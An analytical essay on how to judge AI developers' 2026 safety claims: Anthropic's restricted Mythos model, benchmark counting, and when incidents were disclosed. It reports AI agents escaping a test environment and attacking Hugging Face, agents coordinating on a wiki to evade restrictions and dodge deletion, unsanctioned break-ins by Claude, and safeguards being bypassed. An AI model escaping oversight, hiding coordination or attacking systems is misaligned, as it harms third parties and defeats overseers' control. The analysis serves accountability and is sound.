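The quiet months that followed don't show who was right, since the precaution itself may have prevented harm and some misuse may have gone unnoticed. Better evidence came later, when companies released far more powerful models without a catastrophe, so GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI feared. But OpenAI had to decide before it could know this, so its fear could have been sincere even if it was mistaken.

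No other major developer withheld a model as too dangerous until Anthropic did, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. By then Amodei, who had been involved in the earlier false alarm, was running Anthropic. That false alarm is a reason to discount the new warning somewhat, but it is only one case, and the new warning came with much more evidence.

### What Anthropic claimed in April 2026

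Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (exploitable software flaws), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them. It warned that if such abilities spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

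Anthropic therefore had no plans to offer Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that look after important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers got hold of a similar model. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it eventually wanted everyone to be able to use models this capable, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

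Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provided the technical evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They had asked Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment, which left out some of the browser's defences.

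Carlini and colleagues looked for new flaws by running many copies of the model on each program and telling each copy to concentrate on a different file. Their best-known discovery was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It came from about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total. The successful run cost less than $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Because they reported the number of runs, readers could see how much searching the best result took.

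Readers couldn't check most of the other discoveries, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published 15 cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from documents about some of the flaws. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can use its hash to confirm that the company already had it in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash doesn't show what is in a file, which could even be empty. Publishing hashes would still be risky for a bluffing company, because people would notice if the documents never appeared. But 15 documents chosen by Anthropic can't confirm a claim about thousands of flaws.

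Samples gave better evidence about the thousands of reported flaws. In April, security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic itself published a less flattering figure in its *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May, which covered 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, found that 91% of these were real but only 62% deserved a high or critical rating. The samples may have differed in other ways, but anyone who relied on the April figure would have trusted the model's ratings too much.

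### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It couldn't complete a second simulation, which involved industrial systems.

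The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. In Scientific American's article, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. AISI acknowledged that it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker who let it process more might do better. The missing defenders make the model look more dangerous than it would be in practice, while the text limit makes it look less dangerous, and the size of the net error is unknown.

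OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon appeared to match Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% in an AISI comparison on expert-level tasks. Since no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch, some people concluded that Anthropic had been exaggerating.

Part of the confusion arose because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that some tests used an early internal version. Glasswing participants received a much stronger version in April. The early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, so the people who made the comparison weren't necessarily wrong, but they were describing a different model from the one the partners had. Several tests were also too easy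 to show a difference between the models, because both scored close to the maximum.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version. That version completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck, but the success on the second simulation fits Epoch AI's account.

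Giving testers an early version of a model lowers its score, much as weak elicitation does. In this case, it made Mythos Preview look less dangerous than the version its partners were using. An ordinary explanation is that anyone who tests a model before its release may have to test an unfinished one.

### Separating the model's ability from the search effort

Epoch AI considers writing exploits separately from finding vulnerabilities. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

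Some of these benchmarks give every model the same flaws to exploit, so a larger search can't explain a higher score. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. Mythos Preview wrote exploits of the most serious kind for 21 of them. No other model wrote one under the same conditions, although one did for two flaws with its own special tools. On another benchmark, with 898 flaws and a two-hour limit for each, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. Anthropic had supported both benchmarks and ran the tests of these two models itself, which left it some room for hidden actions. But it gave its results and transcripts from the first benchmark to the researchers who had built that benchmark, and they verified the results.

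It is harder to tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI looked at public records of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This looks like strong support for Anthropic's warning, but the organisations were also searching much harder than before. In the terms of Holmström's model, which nobody seems to have applied to this case:

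recorded vulnerabilities = ability + search effort + noise

The noise includes delays before a flaw enters the public records. (Multiplying ability by effort would be more realistic, but the equation still works if each term is a logarithm.) The employers in Holmström's model can subtract effort because they know how much to expect. Here, the precaution itself produced the extra effort. Anthropic thought the model was dangerous, so it gave defenders up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws. They found many, and the total then looked like proof of the danger. This would have happened even if Anthropic had been sincere and every flaw had been real.

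In May the 21 organisations recorded about 3.6 times as many serious vulnerabilities as the 2025 baseline. Epoch AI couldn't tell how much of the increase came from the model and how much from any increase in spending on searches. If spending had stayed at its 2025 level, the model would have made each dollar 3.6 times as productive. If spending had doubled, each dollar would have found 1.8 times as many flaws as in 2025. If it had quadrupled, each dollar would have found slightly fewer than in 2025, which could happen even with a better model because the easiest flaws tend to be found first.

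The spending could have mattered a great deal. If $20,000 paid for a thousand runs on OpenBSD, $100 million would pay for about 5,000 searches of that size. The OpenBSD search produced several dozen findings besides the famous one, though many may have been minor. So the partners could have reached a very large total by searching a lot of software for the first time with a good model, even one no better than its predecessor.

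Epoch AI cites some evidence that older models were already good at finding security flaws. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw that someone else has located is easier than finding it in a large program. Carlini and colleagues themselves wrote that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked.

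The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, could also compare Mythos Preview with earlier tools. People had already checked curl's code thoroughly, including with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four others that turned out to be false. In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, called the launch an "amazingly successful marketing stunt" and said he saw no evidence that the model found problems better than the earlier tools had.

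Curl had more flaws left than this result might suggest. A later community effort found 18 more vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Stenberg reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that another 22 were due for repair in October. The later searchers may have had better tools or tried harder. A low count is as hard to interpret as a high one if we don't know how much effort went into the search.

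Firefox had a much larger increase. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates how much of it was due to the model. By his rough count, Firefox's developers fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March, when they had Opus 4.6, help from Anthropic and a new system for running the search. In April, with Mythos Preview, the system found 271 flaws, from which he subtracts about 37 that the model hadn't found. The monthly number rose by a factor of about 2.6 before Mythos Preview and by another factor of 3.6 with it. Wiblin concludes that the search system and the model were both important. His estimate would give the model too much credit if the developers also searched harder in April than in March.

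### From a restricted model to a general release

In its update of 22 May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview publicly. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes. A week later, 18 days after the May update, it released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved from the April restriction to a public version.

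Anthropic said that the safeguards had since become strong enough. Fable 5 ran alongside separate AI systems that looked for dangerous requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and passed them to a weaker model. The company admitted that they would also catch harmless requests, but said that more than 95% of sessions were unaffected. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the safeguards, though AISI had made some progress towards one in a short test. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before the launch.

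The release was broadly consistent with the plan Anthropic had announced in April, and the company's account of its safeguards would explain the timing. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and a popular new product would help with that. A company would release the model promptly if it had just finished its safeguards or if it wanted the revenue, so we can't tell from the speed of the release which mattered more.

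Limited computing capacity may also have mattered. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5 and planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough capacity. If the company was short of capacity in June, it may also have been short in April, and would then have had to limit the number of users anyway.

But a shortage of chips doesn't explain all of Anthropic's restrictions. From 9 June anyone could buy access to Fable 5, while Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards against hacking requests. Anthropic was willing to sell the model to everyone, but it still restricted the hacking abilities. Both versions cost the same, $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $50 per million produced. This counts against the idea that Anthropic was restricting access to sell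 exclusivity, at least by June. The earlier Mythos Preview had cost more than twice as much once the free credits ran out.

The safeguards also prevented outsiders from using the public model to check the April claims. According to Anthropic, the safeguards stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's tests of offensive hacking. After the release, independent testers still needed Anthropic's permission to measure the abilities that had caused the alarm. Any effective safeguard would have this effect, whatever the developer's reason for adding it.

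On 12 June the American government restricted foreigners' access to both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then tested other models and reported that many weaker ones could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

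AISLE had made a similar comparison to question how special Mythos Preview was. In April Anthropic had been warning of danger, but in June it had an interest in showing that Fable 5 was safe. The two positions are compatible, because a model can have a rare ability that a particular test doesn't reveal. A comparison of models on the same task is good evidence, whichever side it helps. But a regulator who expected Anthropic always to exaggerate danger would have adjusted its June results in the wrong direction.

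Fortune (2026) reports that AI researchers were furious to learn that Fable 5 also had undisclosed restrictions on what it would do for them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that companies use safety hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. In April he had criticised people who claimed Anthropic had made Mythos up. He had learned nothing new about the model's hacking ability, but his remark shows how a hidden precaution can make people more suspicious of the visible ones.

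### Was the restriction a marketing strategy?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. He also finds it suspicious that developers have fixed so few of the flaws and that Anthropic won't release details. By 22 May, developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

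Anthropic had answered part of this in its update. Developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and much of that time remained. Some had so many reports that they asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also thought its count missed some patches. If it is right, we should expect a low patch count whether or not the model is exceptional. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is stronger, but it also weakens his own conclusion, because without the details he can't show that Mythos is no better than other models.

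Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, was less certain. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he guessed that the model was probably not as bad as Anthropic claimed, but called the company's restraint admirable. He relayed a friend's point that outsiders can't tell real concern from fear used as marketing. He thought this made government oversight of releases more important, since the public otherwise depends on the judgment of individual chief executives, an argument that applies even if Anthropic is sincere.

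Others may have amplified the warning for reasons of their own. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that security companies and corporate security chiefs have an incentive to emphasise how bad a new development could be. Martin added that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity. When a bank or security firm repeated Anthropic's warning, it may have had independent evidence from using the model or may just have been cautious.

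Some independent observers thought the restriction was right. The developer Simon Willison accepted it on the day of the announcement, in a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further, arguing in *Claude Mythos #3* that leading AI companies usually play down their fears, with some exceptions, mostly early on and in recruiting. He thinks Mythos Preview attracted attention because people could readily confirm that it was good, and that Anthropic would have attracted far more by releasing it.

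Mowshowitz makes a good case against the idea that Anthropic made up the abilities. Dozens of partners were using the model, and AISI had tested it, so a false claim would soon have been exposed. His argument is less effective against subtler marketing, in which a company describes a real advance in the most alarming terms. It is easier for customers to confirm that a model finds flaws than to confirm that its release would have been a disaster. And a company that couldn't yet serve everyone might have gained more from dramatically restricting access than from a release that disappointed many customers.

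Wiblin put the chance that people had overstated Mythos's abilities at about 50%. He argues that it matters little to the public whether Mythos or some other model causes the danger. If older models can find the same flaws, the situation is more worrying, because attackers may already have what they need. He also thinks the absence of disasters is weak evidence, because safeguards might be working, attackers might be slow to adapt, or most break-ins might still be undetected.

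Wiblin also withdrew his own claim, made in an April video, that Mythos could break into almost any computer on Earth. He later decided that this went too far, because a model that finds serious flaws in a system may still be unable to combine them into a successful attack. Anthropic hadn't claimed that much in its announcement. Some of the exaggeration that reached the public therefore came from people who had no shares to sell but overstated the evidence they had read.

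### What each explanation predicts

Much of what outsiders needed to know was on Anthropic's side of the release, or on its partners'.

| Visible to outsiders | Hidden from outsiders |
|---|---|
| The launch partners | Which organisations Anthropic refused, and why |
| The offer of up to $100 million in credits | How much each partner spent on searching, including staff time |
| The number of flaws found | How many an older model would have found with the same effort |
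| The dates of each release | When Anthropic thought its safeguards were ready, and how much computing capacity it had |
| The public warnings | What Anthropic's staff privately thought the danger was |

Some of this evidence should look different depending on why the company restricted the release. The company may have sincerely wanted to prevent harm, or it may have acted purely to increase sales or influence. It may also have believed in the danger and still shaped its response to suit its business.

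| Evidence | Sincere precaution | Commercial strategy | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Those who protect important software, even if they can't pay | Those who pay the most or bring the most publicity | Those who protect important software, with valuable customers near the front |
| When access widens | When safeguards meet a standard | When capacity, competition or a share sale makes it profitable | When safeguards meet a standard, which may bend under pressure |
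| Private estimates of danger | As high as the public ones | Lower than the public ones | High, but less dramatic than the public ones |
| Later tests of the claims | Mistakes in either direction | Real strengths described as alarmingly as possible, or false claims | Mostly accurate claims, with the most alarming first |

The list of partners fits all three explanations. Anthropic gave access to people who maintain free software and had little to offer it commercially, as a precaution would require. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also launch partners, and all three sell access to Anthropic's models. But they also run much of the world's computing, so a company that cared only about security would have invited them too. A list of organisations that Anthropic turned away would be more useful, especially if some had offered to pay a high price.

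In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who must apply and qualify. It was therefore still vetting people six months after the first announcement, by which time a publicity stunt would already have served its purpose. This is some evidence that its strategy was not purely commercial, though vetting also protects a company from blame if a customer misuses its model.

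The benchmarks are good evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits, but they are weaker evidence of why Anthropic restricted it. If the model hadn't been better, a sincere explanation would have been harder to believe, although Anthropic could have made an honest mistake. But a company that wanted publicity would also prefer to advertise a real advance. The rise in recorded vulnerabilities is even weaker evidence of motive, since a generous supply of free credits would produce it under any of the three explanations.

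Researchers could separate ability from effort by running Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same version of the same software, with the same budget and instructions. Reviewers would judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Neither model could have searched the software before, because an earlier search would have removed the easiest flaws.

Separating the motives would require Anthropic's internal records. If Anthropic wrote down in April what its safeguards had to achieve, and Fable 5 met that standard in June, the case for sincere precaution would be much stronger. If it changed the standard shortly before the release, the reason would matter, since its engineers might have learned something or its sales staff might have wanted an earlier release. Even such records may not be conclusive, since General Foods' files in the coffee case pointed to several motives.

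## Document evidence: what AI developers' reports and announcements show

Outsiders seldom see AI developers' internal files, so they judge the companies mainly by their published system cards, safety policies, incident reports and executive statements. Comparing several of these documents can reveal choices that a reader of only one would miss.

### Two developers' hacking tests side by side

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish many results on hacking, but they often count successes differently. Epoch AI had to deal with these differences when it combined benchmarks for its review of Mythos Preview, and its notes describe the tests each company designed for itself.

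| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into a system to find a hidden "flag"; attack one of 15 simulated networks | Exploit one of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold digital money) that thieves had exploited before |
| Attempts counted | 12 for the flags, 16 for the networks | 8 |
| Main result | Share of tasks completed | Simulated dollars stolen |

If a test counts 8 attempts, a model passes a task by succeeding at least once in 8 tries. Suppose a model had the same chance of success at every task. Its score would depend heavily on the number of attempts:

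| Chance of success per attempt | Score with 1 attempt | With 8 | With 12 | With 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 72% | 81% |
| 30% | 30% | 94% | 99% | Over 99% |

Readers can't tell from the final score alone what a model would score with a different number of attempts. A model that scores 72% with 12 attempts per task might have a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt, or it might always solve 72% of the tasks and never solve the rest. With one attempt per task, the first model would score about 10% and the second 72%.

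OpenAI's description of its flag exercises is also ambiguous. OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each exercise and reports a result for 12, "over the best set of rollouts [attempts]". If that means the best 12 of the 16, one success is enough for a full pass. The usual formula averages over every possible set of 12, so one success in 16 would count as only 75% of a pass.

Counting many attempts makes a model look more dangerous, which is sensible when attackers can keep trying. Other choices make OpenAI's models look safer. OpenAI uses 34 of the 40 web applications with known flaws in CVE-Bench, and gives the model neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. OpenAI may have good technical reasons for leaving out the other six, but a model that solved half of the 34 could have scored anywhere from 42.5% to 57.5% on all 40.

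Even a success rate depends on the choice of denominator. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws in a benchmark, or 17%. But the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60–70% of those flaws allow the required kind of attack. If the true share is 65%, the model succeeded on 27% of the flaws where success was possible.

One company's results are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI rebuilt the set-up for its capture-the-flag exercises between its o3 and GPT-5 models, so any jump in scores between them could come partly from the new set-up. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 listed tests of web hacking, cryptography, exploit writing, reverse engineering and network attacks, and a public benchmark, Cybench. By 2026 Mythos Preview had nearly reached the maximum on Cybench, so Anthropic had a good reason to add harder tests. Epoch AI thinks one of these may be the closest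 thing to a measure of how well models find unknown vulnerabilities, the ability that critics of Mythos Preview doubted most. But Anthropic keeps that test private, so outsiders can't repeat it.

Readers also need to know which version of a model was tested. Developers sometimes test a version that refuses fewer hacking requests, since refusals would hide what the model can do. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, an essay about a July 2026 incident, points out that OpenAI did this without disclosing how it had reduced the refusals. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

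CyScenarioBench, a shared test built by the security company Irregular, avoids some of these problems. Irregular told Epoch AI that scores from different developers are comparable. With one attempt counted, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of its scenarios, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. These results support Anthropic's claim of a real advance better than its in-house scores do, because Anthropic didn't design the test or choose how to count successes.

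### One published score from many private tests

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish a score for only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by letting people vote between two anonymous answers. The researchers found that the site let companies test several private variants at once without having to publish the results. Meta tested 27 shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. The researchers think their counts are too low because the counts exclude the site's specialised rankings for images and code. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer that also entered four private variants in the same period.

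The Arena measures which answers people like, not how dangerous a model is, but selection works the same way. If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good, and luck had given each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would have been about 20 points too high on average. The Arena replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, not the highest score from private testing. If it scores that model on new votes, the 20 points due to luck should disappear. But variants also differ in how well they suit the voters, and a company that tries 27 can keep the one voters like best, an advantage that new votes won't remove.

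The score is misleading if customers then get a different model. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, which puzzled users who thought it was worse than some lower-ranked models. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a possible explanation: Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users had.

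LMArena, the company that runs the site, disputed several of the paper's numbers in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 40.9%, not 8.8%. It also rejected the claim that private testing could add more than 100 points, because the numbers behind that claim had not come from the Arena. Willison was disappointed that the Arena's first replies ignored the incentive to enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

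Afterwards, the Arena said it was working with the researchers to amend their claims. According to The Decoder, the Arena was also reviewing some of their recommendations, but denied that entering more variants automatically gives a company an advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, as published at NeurIPS, still concludes that companies' ability to choose their best score biased the rankings.

A developer that wanted to look safe could likewise test 27 versions of a model and publish only the lowest danger score. If the version with that score also scored low in a new test, and the developer released it, the public would get a safer model.

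### Evidence that developers understate danger

Safety thresholds give developers a reason to want low scores. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards during development too. An internal group advises on these decisions, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

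Companies' safety frameworks may also come to matter more. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria and note that new laws increasingly use them to hold companies to account. A company will then have more to lose if a model's test score crosses a threshold the company set itself.

In July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a closed test environment. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an AI company. On 25 July Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) raised the possibility that OpenAI had already passed its Critical level for hacking. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target without human guidance.

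On 7 August OpenAI decided that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. This counts against the idea that OpenAI was determined to keep its scores below the threshold, because it could have tested Astra less thoroughly but instead reported a result that delayed its own research. The experts may still have been right about the models in the July attack, which were attacking a real company instead of an artificial target.

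OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as its models approached the limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One could tell whether OpenAI was improving its rules or avoiding them by checking whether the new version lets it do anything with Astra that the old one would have prohibited.

Tests can also understate danger without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had missed. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted, so a short test would probably have been too easy. OpenAI paused its staff's access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing and for describing the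 problem in detail, although the problem itself worried him.

Anthropic's first count of its incidents was too low. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic admitted that this review had missed some tests with internet access, including one that led to a fourth break-in. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Because Anthropic published these numbers, readers can see how much wider the second search was. But Anthropic acknowledges that its total of four excludes an incident AISI found in its own testing of Mythos 5, so comparing companies by their incident counts would be misleading.

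The clearest example of withheld information involves a German wiki where OpenAI's agents left each other messages, including some about escaping their restrictions. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that when an administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". The activity was under way by 19 June, but OpenAI didn't acknowledge it until September. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that the company kept quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack. It may have wanted to avoid another scandal, or its investigators may have been busy with the larger incident.

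Outside reviewers sometimes see evidence that the public can't. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reviewed a 2025 report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR saw unpublished evidence, but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of important assumptions. Anthropic says that METR and an internal team both agreed with its risk estimate, but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it.

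Even reviewers who work inside a company may have limited access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. The reviewers couldn't question the model involved or directly examine data from the company's computer systems. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

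### When incidents and pauses became public

To judge whether a company held back bad news, one needs to know when it learned the news as well as when the event happened. The companies' own accounts and press reports give the following dates for 2026:

| Event | When it happened | When the company learned of it | When it became public | Longest delay after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July | 20 July | 21 July | 1 day |
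| Three break-ins by Claude | April or later | 23–30 July | 30 July | 7 days |
| OpenAI's first pause | From late July | Immediately | 18 August | About 4 weeks |
| Astra may be at the Critical level | – | 7 August | 18 August | 11 days |
| Fourth break-in by Claude | January | August or early September | 9 September | 39 days |
| An OpenAI agent reaches the internet | 20 September | 20 September or later | 25 September | 5 days |

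If Anthropic's account is accurate, the long gaps between its incidents and its disclosures arose mostly because it hadn't noticed the incidents. Willison (2026) noted that the earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, but *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Bad news could also cluster because companies hide it until another company's news comes out, as in the model by Acharya and colleagues. The dates fit both explanations, and only Anthropic's records could show whether anyone there had noticed the April incident before 23 July.

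The fourth incident is no clearer. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, so it may have expected outsiders to discover the incident anyway. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* referred to the three incidents the company had already reported. Anthropic may have known about the fourth by then and waited to finish its analysis, or it may not have found the incident yet.

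*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI already knew about the pause, so it chose to wait before announcing it. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the halt as evidence of "pacing model development" and described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Yet OpenAI's own post described halting some work immediately after the Hugging Face attack.

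If the pause was mainly for repairs, OpenAI would have had to stop anyway, so the pause would be weak evidence that it was willing to slow down. A pause meant to persuade rivals to slow down would also have worked better if the rivals had known about it at the time. But OpenAI had a good reason not to announce the pause right away, because doing so might have alerted attackers to weaknesses it hadn't fixed. And on 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, which is better evidence that it was accepting a real delay.

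The finding about Astra became partly public earlier than the table suggests. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 10 August 2026) reported that OpenAI had halted some internal work on a new model.

The timing of the September disclosure looks more suspicious. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a speech in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for global standards. He gave it after an agent got round OpenAI's restrictions on 20 September but before the company disclosed the incident. Withholding the news would have spared him awkward questions about OpenAI's controls, but releasing it could have strengthened his case for standards, so we can't be sure which would have served him better.

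Five days is also a short time to write a technical report. OpenAI had taken about five weeks to publish one on the Hugging Face attack. These dates alone are not enough to distinguish strategy from ordinary reporting delay. We would also need to know when Altman heard about the incident and when the report was ready.

The September disclosure may also have been incomplete. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the research group Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

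The length of the second pause is uncertain too. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives it as 11 days, ending on 1 October. But IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it first stopped the affected training run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest, so the full pause may have been shorter. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documents before any major reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI may have written it because of the incident, or brought forward work it had already planned.

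### Share sales and the debate over limits

On 1 June, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares, and OpenAI did the same on 8 June. According to The Next Web, OpenAI filed on the same day that it published its proposal for an international body that could slow AI development. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June.

The June dates alone are not evidence of strategy, because both companies often write about risk and the timing could be a coincidence. For example, a hypothetical company that publishes a major warning once every two weeks on average, at random times, has about a 40% chance of publishing at least one in any given week. A better test would compare how often each company issued warnings in the months before and after it started preparing to sell shares. Even an increase would have an innocent explanation if the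 company's models had become more dangerous over the same period.

In late November the two companies began to discuss a way to measure how far AI had advanced. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, using perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that their proposal would require developers to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

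Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

If Kaplan is right, a limit on perplexity would encourage a new kind of signal jamming. A developer close to the limit could use reinforcement learning to make its model more capable while keeping the model's perplexity steady, so regulators would see the same number even though the danger had grown.

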